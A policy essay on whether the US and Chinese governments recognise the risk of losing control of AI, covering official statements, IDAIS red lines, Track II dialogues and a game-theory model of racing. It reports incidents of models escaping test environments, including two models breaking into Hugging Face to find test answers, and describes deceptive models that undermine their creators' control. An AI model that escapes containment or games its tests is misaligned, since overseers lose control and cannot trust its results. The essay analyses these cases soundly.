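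The index mostly measures what companies disclose, and Chinese companies tell their regulators things that they don't tell the public. A low grade is therefore better evidence that a company says little in public than that it is unaware of the dangers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, looked at essays that leaders of American laboratories have written since 2024 about what could go wrong, such as "An Alien Mind" by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and found that their Chinese counterparts don't write them. American executives can hope that such essays will influence a law, while Chinese executives may prefer to leave the subject to the Party.

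An incident with one of their own models has at least given Chinese engineers a warning. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the controls of a closed test environment used by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

### Beijing's warnings

The Chinese government first described a future loss of control in an AI safety framework released in September 2024 under the guidance of its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The drafters couldn't rule out that AI might one day obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, released a year later, added that AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and adopted the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss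 of control". The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the regulator's website linked this principle to threats to human survival.

The framework sets out a sudden leap followed by a search for resources and power, which is very close to the danger Western researchers describe when they write about superintelligence. This is good evidence that some Chinese officials recognise the same danger, whatever they call it. It's weaker evidence of how much they worry about it, because the framework is guidance, not law, and loss of control is one of many risks it lists.

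China also has an organisation that it presents as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of existing institutions with Tsinghua University at its centre. CnAISDA gives a platform to people who seem worried about catastrophe, including Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. But in mid-2025 its main job was to represent China abroad. It didn't test models itself, though some of its members did.

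Singer and colleagues think the government supported the association mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. One member, a centre for industrial development under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, may be there to balance the members who care most about safety.

Senior Chinese officials have also spoken about the danger, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. In 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that everyone ignores. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures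 "to forestall loss of control".

MIRI wants governments to agree to stop the development of superintelligence, and it chose these statements because they are encouraging. Several only call for global governance in general terms. The collection shows that concern about keeping AI under human control has reached the top of the Chinese government, but not how often officials there dismiss or ignore the danger.

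### The *Qiushi* essay

The most alarming official language appeared in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, on 16 November 2026. Qing (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Real-World Challenges of Global AI Governance"), lists risks that cross borders, including fake recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on cities' water and power systems, and military systems that leave commanders less time to decide. Qing says it is "even more alarming" that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals people didn't expect and even threaten human survival.

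The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion", *zhineng baofa*, is ambiguous. jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "intelligence burst", which need not involve AI improving itself faster and faster. The warning about human survival is just as clear under that reading.

*Qiushi* belongs to the Party's Central Committee, publishes Xi's speeches and explains the leadership's thinking to officials. Its editors probably wouldn't print a warning about human survival if they thought the leadership considered the idea absurd. But an essay in *Qiushi* has less authority than a leader's speech or a Party directive, and it doesn't bind any ministry or company. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs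 adds that others may read it as the journal's view and not as a change of policy.

The journal's website repeated the warning word for word on 27 November in an extract, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). This makes it less likely that the editors published the warning without noticing it, but it doesn't show that anyone outside the journal endorsed it.

Qing's recommendations are much milder than the warning and include no call to slow down. Qing wants governments to draw red lines and set up systems for early warning and emergency response, but suggests starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as public health, disaster relief and climate forecasting. Qing also blames "individual countries", which can only mean the United States and perhaps its allies, for damaging trust with export controls.

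Qing also does not discuss the possibility that a Chinese company could lose control of its own model, which would be Beijing's main reason to restrain Chinese laboratories.

### Washington's mixed messages

The US government acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI more clearly in 2023 than it did for most of the next three years. President Biden's executive order that October required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and its definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published six months later, was mostly about winning the AI race, though it conceded that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and proposed research on controlling them.

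On 26 September 2026, just after the Washington summit, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he compared fears about AI to global warming and the investigation into Russian interference, both of which he has called hoaxes. He said people who wanted brakes were trying to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot".

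Three days later he announced a safety accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, submit to independent audits and have a board-level committee review reports on their controls. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement and he still opposes federal legislation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. In November Trump said superintelligence "may be too super".

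A president who really believed the danger was a hoax would have no reason to want audits of whether models are aligned. Trump may object more to slowing down than to the warnings, and may accept any precaution that doesn't slow American companies.

The Trump administration has also acted partly out of public view. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that lets companies voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), a group led by the National Security Agency was to write the rules, which the White House then decided to keep secret. The administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main civilian body for testing AI, to stop publishing its assessments. American officials may therefore know more about loss of control than they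 admit in public, and Chinese officials can't be reassured by tests they don't hear about.

### Which came first, the ambition or the fear?

The founders of some of the most important American AI companies feared superintelligence before they decided that they should be the ones to build it, which suggests that they did not learn of its dangers by pursuing it. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he co-founded OpenAI ten months later. Former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety founded Anthropic in 2021.

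Singer and colleagues trace Chinese officials' interest in the danger to a small group of scientists who became concerned in the late 2010s. Their warnings became more respectable in 2023, when prominent Chinese experts signed an international statement on extinction risk and attended the Bletchley summit. The regulator published its first framework a year before Eddie Wu declared that Alibaba was working towards superintelligence, and version 2.0 nine days before his speech. Chinese officials therefore can't have learned about loss of control from Alibaba's ambition.

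Firms and governments might still have learned of the dangers from a more modest pursuit than superintelligence. In April 2023, the Politburo called for attention to both general AI and preventing risks in the same sentence, but that is consistent with almost any account of whether one led to the other.

Incidents seem to have had a clearer effect, at least on how urgent the warnings sound. In 2024, Chinese regulators wrote about what future AI might do. By November 2026, Qing was writing about what frontier models were already doing. Several events came in between:

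- Early in 2026, an AI agent nicknamed "Lobster" became popular in China and turned out to leak sensitive information.
- In April, Anthropic released Mythos, which could find unknown flaws in widely used software and work out how to attack them. Zhang (2026), in *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, cites both Mythos and the agent as reasons for better governance.
- In July, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

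The July incident made the strongest impression. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safety restrictions to test how well they could exploit software flaws, but had given them no direct internet access. The models broke out of their closed environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material from the test and found a way into its servers. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong (2026) compares them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong mentions sceptics such as Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, but concludes that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk.

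Still, the incident can't have started Chinese concern. In January, People's Daily (2026), the Party's main newspaper, had published Zeng Yi's argument for a slightly slower pace. Xi spoke in Shanghai on 17 July, a week before Zhong's commentary, and Xi's staff had probably drafted the speech before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible.

In the United States, the government's concern about these dangers has depended heavily on domestic politics. Between 2023 and early 2026, American companies became more open about seeking superintelligence and their models became much more capable. Greater ambition and better evidence were not enough to make the government more worried, however, as a new president revoked the old rules and officials spoke less about the danger. Washington's interest revived in 2026, and Duball attributes the pressure for September's accord partly to a series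 of cybersecurity incidents and partly to developers' own calls to slow down.

The pursuit of superintelligence helped somewhat, if indirectly, because the Hugging Face incident would not have happened if OpenAI had not been building very capable agents. But anyone who read about the incident could learn from it, including people in countries with no hope of building superintelligence.

### What recognition has cost

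Warnings about AI can benefit the people who give them. Chinese officials can use them to criticise American companies and to present China as the responsible power. Zhong, for instance, blames the Hugging Face incident on Washington's preference for markets over safety. An American company that warns about its own models also advertises how powerful they are. What each side has given up therefore matters.

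Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* describes how two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, limited access to models that were especially good at cyberattacks so that selected organisations could repair their software first. The companies gave up sales by doing this, at least for a while. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in late 2026 Dario Amodei published a second essay about pacing frontier development, which set out what a law should contain and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own.

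Other promises haven't lasted. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to an alignment team, which it disbanded in 2024. *Fortune* later reported that the team never received that computing power. Duball also cites a *New York Times* report that, months before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models.

The US government took more disruptive action in the summer of 2026. It used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI spent two weeks releasing GPT-5.6 to a restricted group, as De Mooy recounts. Few governments would interrupt their own leading company in the middle of a race without a serious reason. But export controls exist to keep technology away from foreigners, which suggests that officials were at least partly worried about misuse or rivals, a different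 danger from losing control of the models.

China has more binding rules. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a government security assessment before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public. The assessment can delay a launch, but it deals mainly with what chatbots say, especially about politics. But guidelines that regulators issued in May 2026 do identify "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, and they require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to The Straits Times. Chinese standards also allow developers to commission outside safety assessments. These rules are much less demanding than a duty to withhold a model until its developer can show that it will stay under control.

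### Does either side believe the other?

There is much less evidence that either side believes the other is worried. When Anthropic called for slower development in September 2026, the *Global Times* dismissed the idea as a "Cold War" tactic. The same month, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten China's critical infrastructure. Chen may also fear that such models could escape their makers' control, but this warning was about American models endangering China, and Chen proposed stronger Chinese security in response.

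Trump was suspicious of critics at home, but his reasoning was much the same as that in the *Global Times* article. In both cases, people who ask for restraint are suspected of wanting the speaker's country to lose.

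## What scientists and unofficial dialogues have agreed

Scientists from the United States and China have signed joint warnings about AI since 2023, though officials in the two countries may doubt each other's warnings. The scientists have agreed on things AI systems should never be able to do, and on the need for governments to check developers' claims and eventually each other's, which is much more than either government has promised.

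### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Many of these agreements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Zhang is a former president of Baidu, the Chinese search company. IDAIS says the Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from corporate AI labs.

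The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories. Four worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang Hongjiang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. The Americans included Dawn Song of Berkeley and Max Tegmark of MIT.

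The scientists wrote that AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. They wanted governments to register models above a certain level of ability, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. They also wanted operators to be required to shut down every copy of a system immediately if it crossed a red line, but they didn't yet define the red lines. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

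The scientists defined the red lines at their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself unless people have explicitly approved it and helped
- act to gain undue power or influence
- make it substantially easier for anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
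- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines

The last line protects the other four, because a model that can fool its testers might pass any test. The scientists put the burden of proof on developers. They also suggested enforcing the lines abroad by letting a country's companies sell AI in world markets only if that country's rules passed an international audit.

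Some of the people building AI in China signed this time, including Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, also signed. No signatory listed a leading American developer as an employer.

The scientists' line on self-improvement, which calls for both human approval and human help, matters most for superintelligence. Alibaba's experiment in letting Qwen3.8-Max improve itself would be hard to reconcile with it, because Alibaba had approved the work but no humans participated in it.

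The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, dealt mainly with institutions. The signatories of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) made three proposals:

- **Emergency preparedness.** National safety authorities would meet in a new international body. They would agree to register models, report incidents, make contingency plans and set tripwires, meaning warning signs that trigger a response.
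- **Safety assurance.** A developer whose model passed an early-warning threshold would have to give its own government a "safety case", a quantitative argument that the system is safe. A state could also require independent experts to approve the case before training continued.
- **Verification.** Governments and philanthropists would pay for research into ways of checking developers' claims, and later the claims of other states. Possible methods include audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips.

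Checks between states were the important addition, because without them neither government could rely on the other's word. The scientists also asked governments to keep cooperation on safety separate from their competition over AI's abilities. The signatories included Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic, the first signatory to list a leading American developer as his affiliation.

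Starting with mechanisms in chips would be difficult. Beijing already worries about backdoors in Nvidia's products, so it may not accept an American chip that reports on its user, even though a few Chinese professors have agreed to the idea.

The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai in July 2025 and focused on deception. Earlier statements had treated loss of control mostly as a future problem, but the scientists now wrote that some existing systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts". They called for safety checks before and after release, research on systems that are safe by design, and red lines that an international body could help to verify. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* described the statement as more urgent than earlier ones but noted that it repeated much of their content.

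The Shanghai signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* again included Bowman, along with a co-founder of the Chinese start-up StepFun and Dan Hendrycks, who advises Elon Musk's xAI. Two signatories came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute that helps write China's AI standards.

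The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, was mostly about criminals and terrorists. The participants predicted that non-state groups with very limited resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces their statement, which gives the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination. The Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements had named neither country. The London statement mentions loss of control only briefly, as one of the dangers that cybersecurity problems should warn people about.

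The shift in focus to terrorists probably makes the statement easier for both governments to accept, since they can fear terrorists without limiting their own ambitions. It also makes the statement weaker evidence that pursuing superintelligence leads to agreement.

The London demands would still constrain developers. The scientists wanted governments and companies to agree on levels of cyber ability that would trigger tests and, if necessary, a delayed release, all under a legal compact rather than voluntary promises alone. They thought delays especially important for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once people have downloaded them. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep open-weight models out of official talks, but Yao and Zhang, who both took part in London, evidently thought Chinese and Western scientists could discuss them.

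### Wider appeals

In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, two non-profits launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It urges governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign leaves the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats, but its list of options includes a ban on systems that replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, an idea it credits to Chinese and American scientists. It also cites the IDAIS statement from Beijing by name, so the statement's influence is clear in this case.

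*We urgently call for international red lines to prevent unacceptable AI risks*, the campaign's own page, reports more than 300 prominent supporters. Chinese supporters include Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who studies AI governance. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic's head of information security also signed. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is the only leading commercial developer that signed as an organisation.

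The campaign has had less success with the American and Chinese governments. Its organisers held six workshops in five countries in six months and found the same six concerns at each, including loss of control. They list representatives of the European Union, Britain, India, Japan and several other governments, but none from the United States or China. They also count Vice President Vance among the leaders who have supported binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his preference for cooperating with AI companies over regulating them. Trump and Xi ended their September 2026 summit, three months before the campaign's deadline, without a formal AI agreement.

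The Statement on Superintelligence goes much further. The Future of Life Institute published it on 22 October 2025, when The Jakarta Post's *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported the launch. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the two conditions they set for lifting the ban:

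1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
2. "strong public buy-in"

Both conditions must hold. The American signatories came from across the political spectrum and included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* lists Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang among the Chinese signatories.

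The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. This threshold is lower than Genewein and colleagues', so the ban would start earlier. The signatories don't say who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or whether the public in one country could approve a system that endangered people in another. In a poll by the institute, 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. The statement shows that some eminent Chinese and American scientists would accept a ban, but not that they agree on how it would work.

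The Singapore Consensus concerns research, which is much easier to agree on. It began at a conference in April 2025 that drew over 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), sets out problems that scientists should work on, such as how to measure the risk of losing control of AI and how to test a model for dangerous abilities and tendencies.

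Participants met again in May 2026 and took account of more capable AI agents and growing misuse. Yao, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, sat on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Its contributors wrote in a personal capacity. A common research agenda would help the two countries compare tests, the third step on the scale from a shared vocabulary to verified limits, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act on the results.

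### Track II talks

IDAIS publishes its conclusions, but most Track II talks between American and Chinese experts happen in private. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes recurring dialogues on AI safety and military AI, organised by institutions such as Brookings and Tsinghua. In simulations and tabletop exercises, participants play out a crisis and discuss what each side would do. These exercises can reveal misunderstandings that a joint statement would hide, such as the different definitions of autonomous weapons that American participants took a long time to notice.

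The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, helped organise a workshop in Shanghai in July 2025 on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Its partners included Concordia AI and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), the Chinese side of the Brookings dialogue. The participants met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This let them speak more freely, but outsiders learned little about whether they agreed.

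One Track II group has published a joint position. NTI, an American non-profit, and CACDA, a Chinese arms-control association, reported "significant agreement" on the biological risks facing both countries (NTI and CACDA, 2026). They asked other countries to help keep modern biotechnology out of the hands of non-state actors and to join in assessing new dangers, including those from combining AI with the life sciences. They agreed on a threat from third parties, as the scientists in London did two months later.

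Chinese experts have also made proposals on the harder problem of how countries could check each other. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by CISS, Dong proposes that scientists from China, the United States and other countries work out which abilities need tests, what evidence a developer should provide, and how outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets or a model's weights. Dong concedes that politics would still affect where people draw the red lines and whose data they use for the tests.

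In April 2026, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi made the case for cooperation on Capitol Hill, speaking with Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger at a public meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders had called. Xue proposed "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could develop safety technology together, recognise each other's standards and share systems for monitoring risks. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) describes a "rare alignment" between the speakers. But Sanders had chosen extinction risk and cooperation as the subject, so most of the people he brought together were already worried. The meeting did give Chinese scientists direct access to an American senator, though one with little influence over Trump's policy.

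### Which demands reached governments?

Several of the scientists' ideas later appeared in official documents. This could be because officials listened to the scientists, or because both were reacting to the same events.

| Demand | Later official text | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI under human control (Oxford, 2023) | China's safety framework (2024); Xi's speech (2026) | Meetings and shared advisers, but Chinese officials had raised the issue earlier |
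| Register powerful models (Oxford, 2023) | Biden's order (2023), which required safety reports | None; the order came out first |
| Red lines on self-replication and deception (Beijing, 2024) | None known from either government; a state-backed laboratory has similar ones | Good for the laboratory |
| Emergency plans (Venice, 2024) | Chinese conference documents (2025 and 2026) | Similar content only |
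| Mutual recognition of safety rules (Venice, 2024) | Chinese action plan (2025), on safety tests | Similar content only |
| Verification between states (Venice, 2024) | None known | None |
| A third of research budgets for safety (Oxford, 2023) | None known | None |
| Legally required tests before release (London, 2026) | Trump's order (2026), which is voluntary | None; Anthropic's Mythos is a likelier cause |

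The similar texts in the first two rows can easily mislead readers about who influenced whom. China's ambassador to the United Nations called for a "stop button" in July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting. Biden signed his executive order on 30 October 2023, a day before the Oxford scientists published their statement.

The Venice proposals have closer matches in China. In July 2025, the World AI Conference in Shanghai released a Global AI Governance Action Plan that proposed emergency responses to AI risks, a framework for sharing information about threats, and platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise. Ten months earlier, the scientists had asked states to make their safety frameworks compatible. However, the conference, not the central government, issued the plan, and Concordia AI could find no public body responsible for carrying it out. The following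 year's version, the conference's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), again called for risk warnings and emergency response. Governments commonly want emergency plans, so this idea could have come from many sources other than the Venice proposals.

The best evidence of the dialogues' influence concerns Shanghai AI Laboratory. Two of its researchers signed the Venice statement, and the laboratory later helped host the Shanghai meeting. Its July 2025 framework, like the Beijing list, has red lines on self-replication and deception. Concordia AI co-wrote the framework, and its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement the same month.

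A second overlap in participants led to much less. Wei Kai of CAICT signed the Shanghai statement, which called for global red lines, and chairs a working group of the industry alliance behind China's corporate safety commitments. A few days after the statement, the alliance's backers released a new version of those commitments at the conference. The new version mentioned risks in "frontier fields" but didn't define them or set any red lines.

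The scientists have had access to Chinese leaders. IDAIS reports that participants met senior officials after both the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, and that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. That is the organisers' account, and expressing enthusiasm doesn't commit officials to anything. Before the 2025 conference, Yao and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton also met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. The official summary doesn't reveal which dangers they discussed.

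Three signatories, Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, later helped create CnAISDA, China's AI safety association, as Singer and colleagues describe. Helping to found an association shows more influence than attending a meeting, though that influence came partly from their existing ties to the state.

There is less evidence that the dialogues had access to officials in Washington. None of the five IDAIS meetings took place in the United States, and the organisers' accounts of the first four mention senior Chinese officials but no members of an American administration. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says the Oxford and Beijing statements informed official talks, but it cites only the statements themselves, which can't show who acted on them.

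### What Pugwash achieved

In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, which began bringing together scientists from both sides of the Cold War in 1957. He says Pugwash contributed to several treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, so he has a reason to favor the comparison, but Pugwash did influence the negotiations over nuclear tests.

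In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed, unmanned seismic stations, or "black boxes", which would detect underground nuclear tests and reduce the need for foreign inspectors. That December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that he would accept a few on Soviet territory. The two governments still couldn't agree on the number of inspections, so their treaty didn't cover underground tests. It banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's borders.

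Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) explains why scientists had uneven success. Soviet leaders were hard to reach, but a scientist who persuaded the top leader could change policy quickly. The American system gave scientists many more ways to influence policy, but it gave their opponents just as many ways to block them. The political scientist Emanuel Adler, writing in 1992, put more weight on events inside the United States. In his account, American scientists and strategists first developed the theory of arms control and got the Kennedy administration to listen. The ideas then spread to the Soviet Union, partly through meetings like Pugwash.

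Like the Soviet scientists Evangelista describes, China's AI scientists have a narrow but promising route to the leadership. According to Adler, the United States lacks an administration that has adopted the ideas and wants to negotiate about them.

Nothing comparable to Khrushchev's letter has emerged for IDAIS. The test ban also suggests that governments will agree first on what they can check from a distance. They may be able to see a very large data centre that way, but a model improving itself inside one would be harder to detect, as underground tests were. The verification research proposed in Venice may therefore do more for an eventual treaty than another list of red lines.

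### Who signed, and on whose behalf?

Most signatories don't run the leading AI companies. No signatory of the first four IDAIS statements listed an employer that openly seeks superintelligence, such as OpenAI or Alibaba, and none came from DeepSeek or Moonshot.

These agreements are therefore good evidence that experts in both countries can understand the danger in the same way. But most of the people who agreed aren't pursuing superintelligence, so the agreements are weak evidence that pursuing it brings people to agree. Zhipu is a partial exception, because its chief executive and chief scientist signed different IDAIS statements and the company later supported the red lines call. Pachocki also signed the call, but his signature doesn't commit OpenAI.

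Many of the same people are also behind several of the statements. Yao signed the first four IDAIS statements, took part in the fifth meeting, supported the red lines call and the proposed ban on superintelligence, and helped steer the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Bengio and Ya-Qin Zhang have similar records. The organisers of these meetings invite people who take the danger seriously, so a sixth statement from the same group would add little.

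Another objection is that Chinese participants may speak with official permission. Some, such as Fu Ying and the two CAICT signatories, clearly have close ties to the state. Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* quotes a news report that described the presence of Chinese officials in Beijing as "tacit official endorsement". Permission makes the scientists' statements less independent evidence of the danger, since colleagues who disagree with the official line may stay silent. It also makes those statements a better guide to what Beijing will tolerate. American signatories are freer to say what they think, so their signatures reveal very little about what Washington would accept.

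China might also allow its scientists to call for restraint because a slower race would help the country that is behind. That is a good reason to discount their general appeals for caution, but less so their demands that would hurt Chinese companies, such as delays to open-weight models or a ban on unsupervised self-improvement. If Beijing approved those demands in advance, it may be willing to discuss them, but letting a professor sign a statement takes much less commitment than imposing the same rule on Alibaba.

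## When fear of a shared danger outweighs the wish to be first

Scientists risk little by signing a joint warning, but a government that stopped its companies from building superintelligence could lose a great deal if its rival carried on. Even if both governments fear the technology, whether they would hold back therefore depends on how their fear of a catastrophe compares with their fear of losing, and on how far each trusts the other. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show how much fear and trust it would take, but not what officials in Washington and Beijing believe.

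### Two games

Supporters of racing have in mind the prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so they betray each other and serve longer than if both had stayed silent.

The trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe is also called the assurance game, or the stag hunt, after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. A hunter who trusts his companion will stay, since his share of a stag is worth more than a hare. If he expects his companion to leave, he will go after a hare too. An agreement can therefore hold without punishment for breaking it, as long as each hunter believes the other will keep it.

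Two countries could end up racing in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, so observers can't tell which game they are in just from seeing them race. The difference matters to diplomats because trust alone can end a race in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma somebody also has to make cheating less rewarding.

### An example with invented payoffs

The perceived chance of a catastrophe can turn one game into the other. Suppose that the United States and China each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. The payoffs below are invented and are the same for both countries:

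- A country that wins safely gets 10, and the loser gets −4. A country that races alone always wins.
- If both hold back, each gets 4.
- If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so a safe race is worth 3 to each on average.
- If anyone races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe, which leaves both countries with −100.

At p = 10 per cent, for example, a country that races alone gets 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1 on average. The table gives a country's average payoff for three values of p.

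| Outcome | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 8.9 | −1 | −23 |
| Both race | 2.0 | −7.3 | −27.9 |
| It holds back alone | −5.0 | −13.6 | −32.8 |

When the chance of disaster, p, is 1 per cent, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Once p exceeds about 5.5 per cent, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each country does best to match the other's choice. If one holds back, the other should too, because a lone racer's average payoff (10 − 110p) is now below the 4 it would get by holding back. If one races, the other still does better by racing, even at 30 per cent, because a country that holds back alone faces the same danger and also loses the race.

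Reducing the prize for being first can have a similar effect to increasing the shared danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone racer gets 4 and joint restraint gives each side 3. They then cut the lone racer's payoff to 3, because being first may not bring domination. Racing is then no longer always the better choice, since a side whose rival holds back gets 3 either way.

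A government that fears the technology more needs less confidence that its rival will hold back. At p = 10 per cent, holding back leaves a country better off than racing by 5 if the other also holds back, and worse off by 6.3 if the other races. Holding back is therefore the better bet if the country puts the chance of the other's restraint above 6.3 ÷ (5 + 6.3), or about 56 per cent. That threshold falls to about 15 per cent when p is 30 per cent, and rises to about 92 per cent when p is 6 per cent.

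Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear the other getting it first even more. It concludes that both must race. Scoring defeat as badly as a catastrophe, at −100 instead of −4, represents this fear and also lowers the value of an even race. The 5.5 per cent threshold doesn't change, because a country that is certain of the other's restraint has no defeat to fear. But the confidence a country needs in the other's restraint rises from 56 to 91 per cent at p = 10 per cent, and from 15 to 59 per cent at p = 30 per cent. An extreme fear of losing therefore doesn't rule out an agreement, but it makes good inspections much more important.

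The example also shows why each government must both recognise the danger and believe that the other does. Suppose Beijing puts the chance of a catastrophe at 30 per cent and Washington puts it at 1 per cent. Washington will race whatever Beijing does. If Beijing knows this, it will race too, because its payoff is −27.9 if it races and −32.8 if it does not. Both will also race if each puts the chance at 30 per cent but thinks the other's estimate is 1 per cent.

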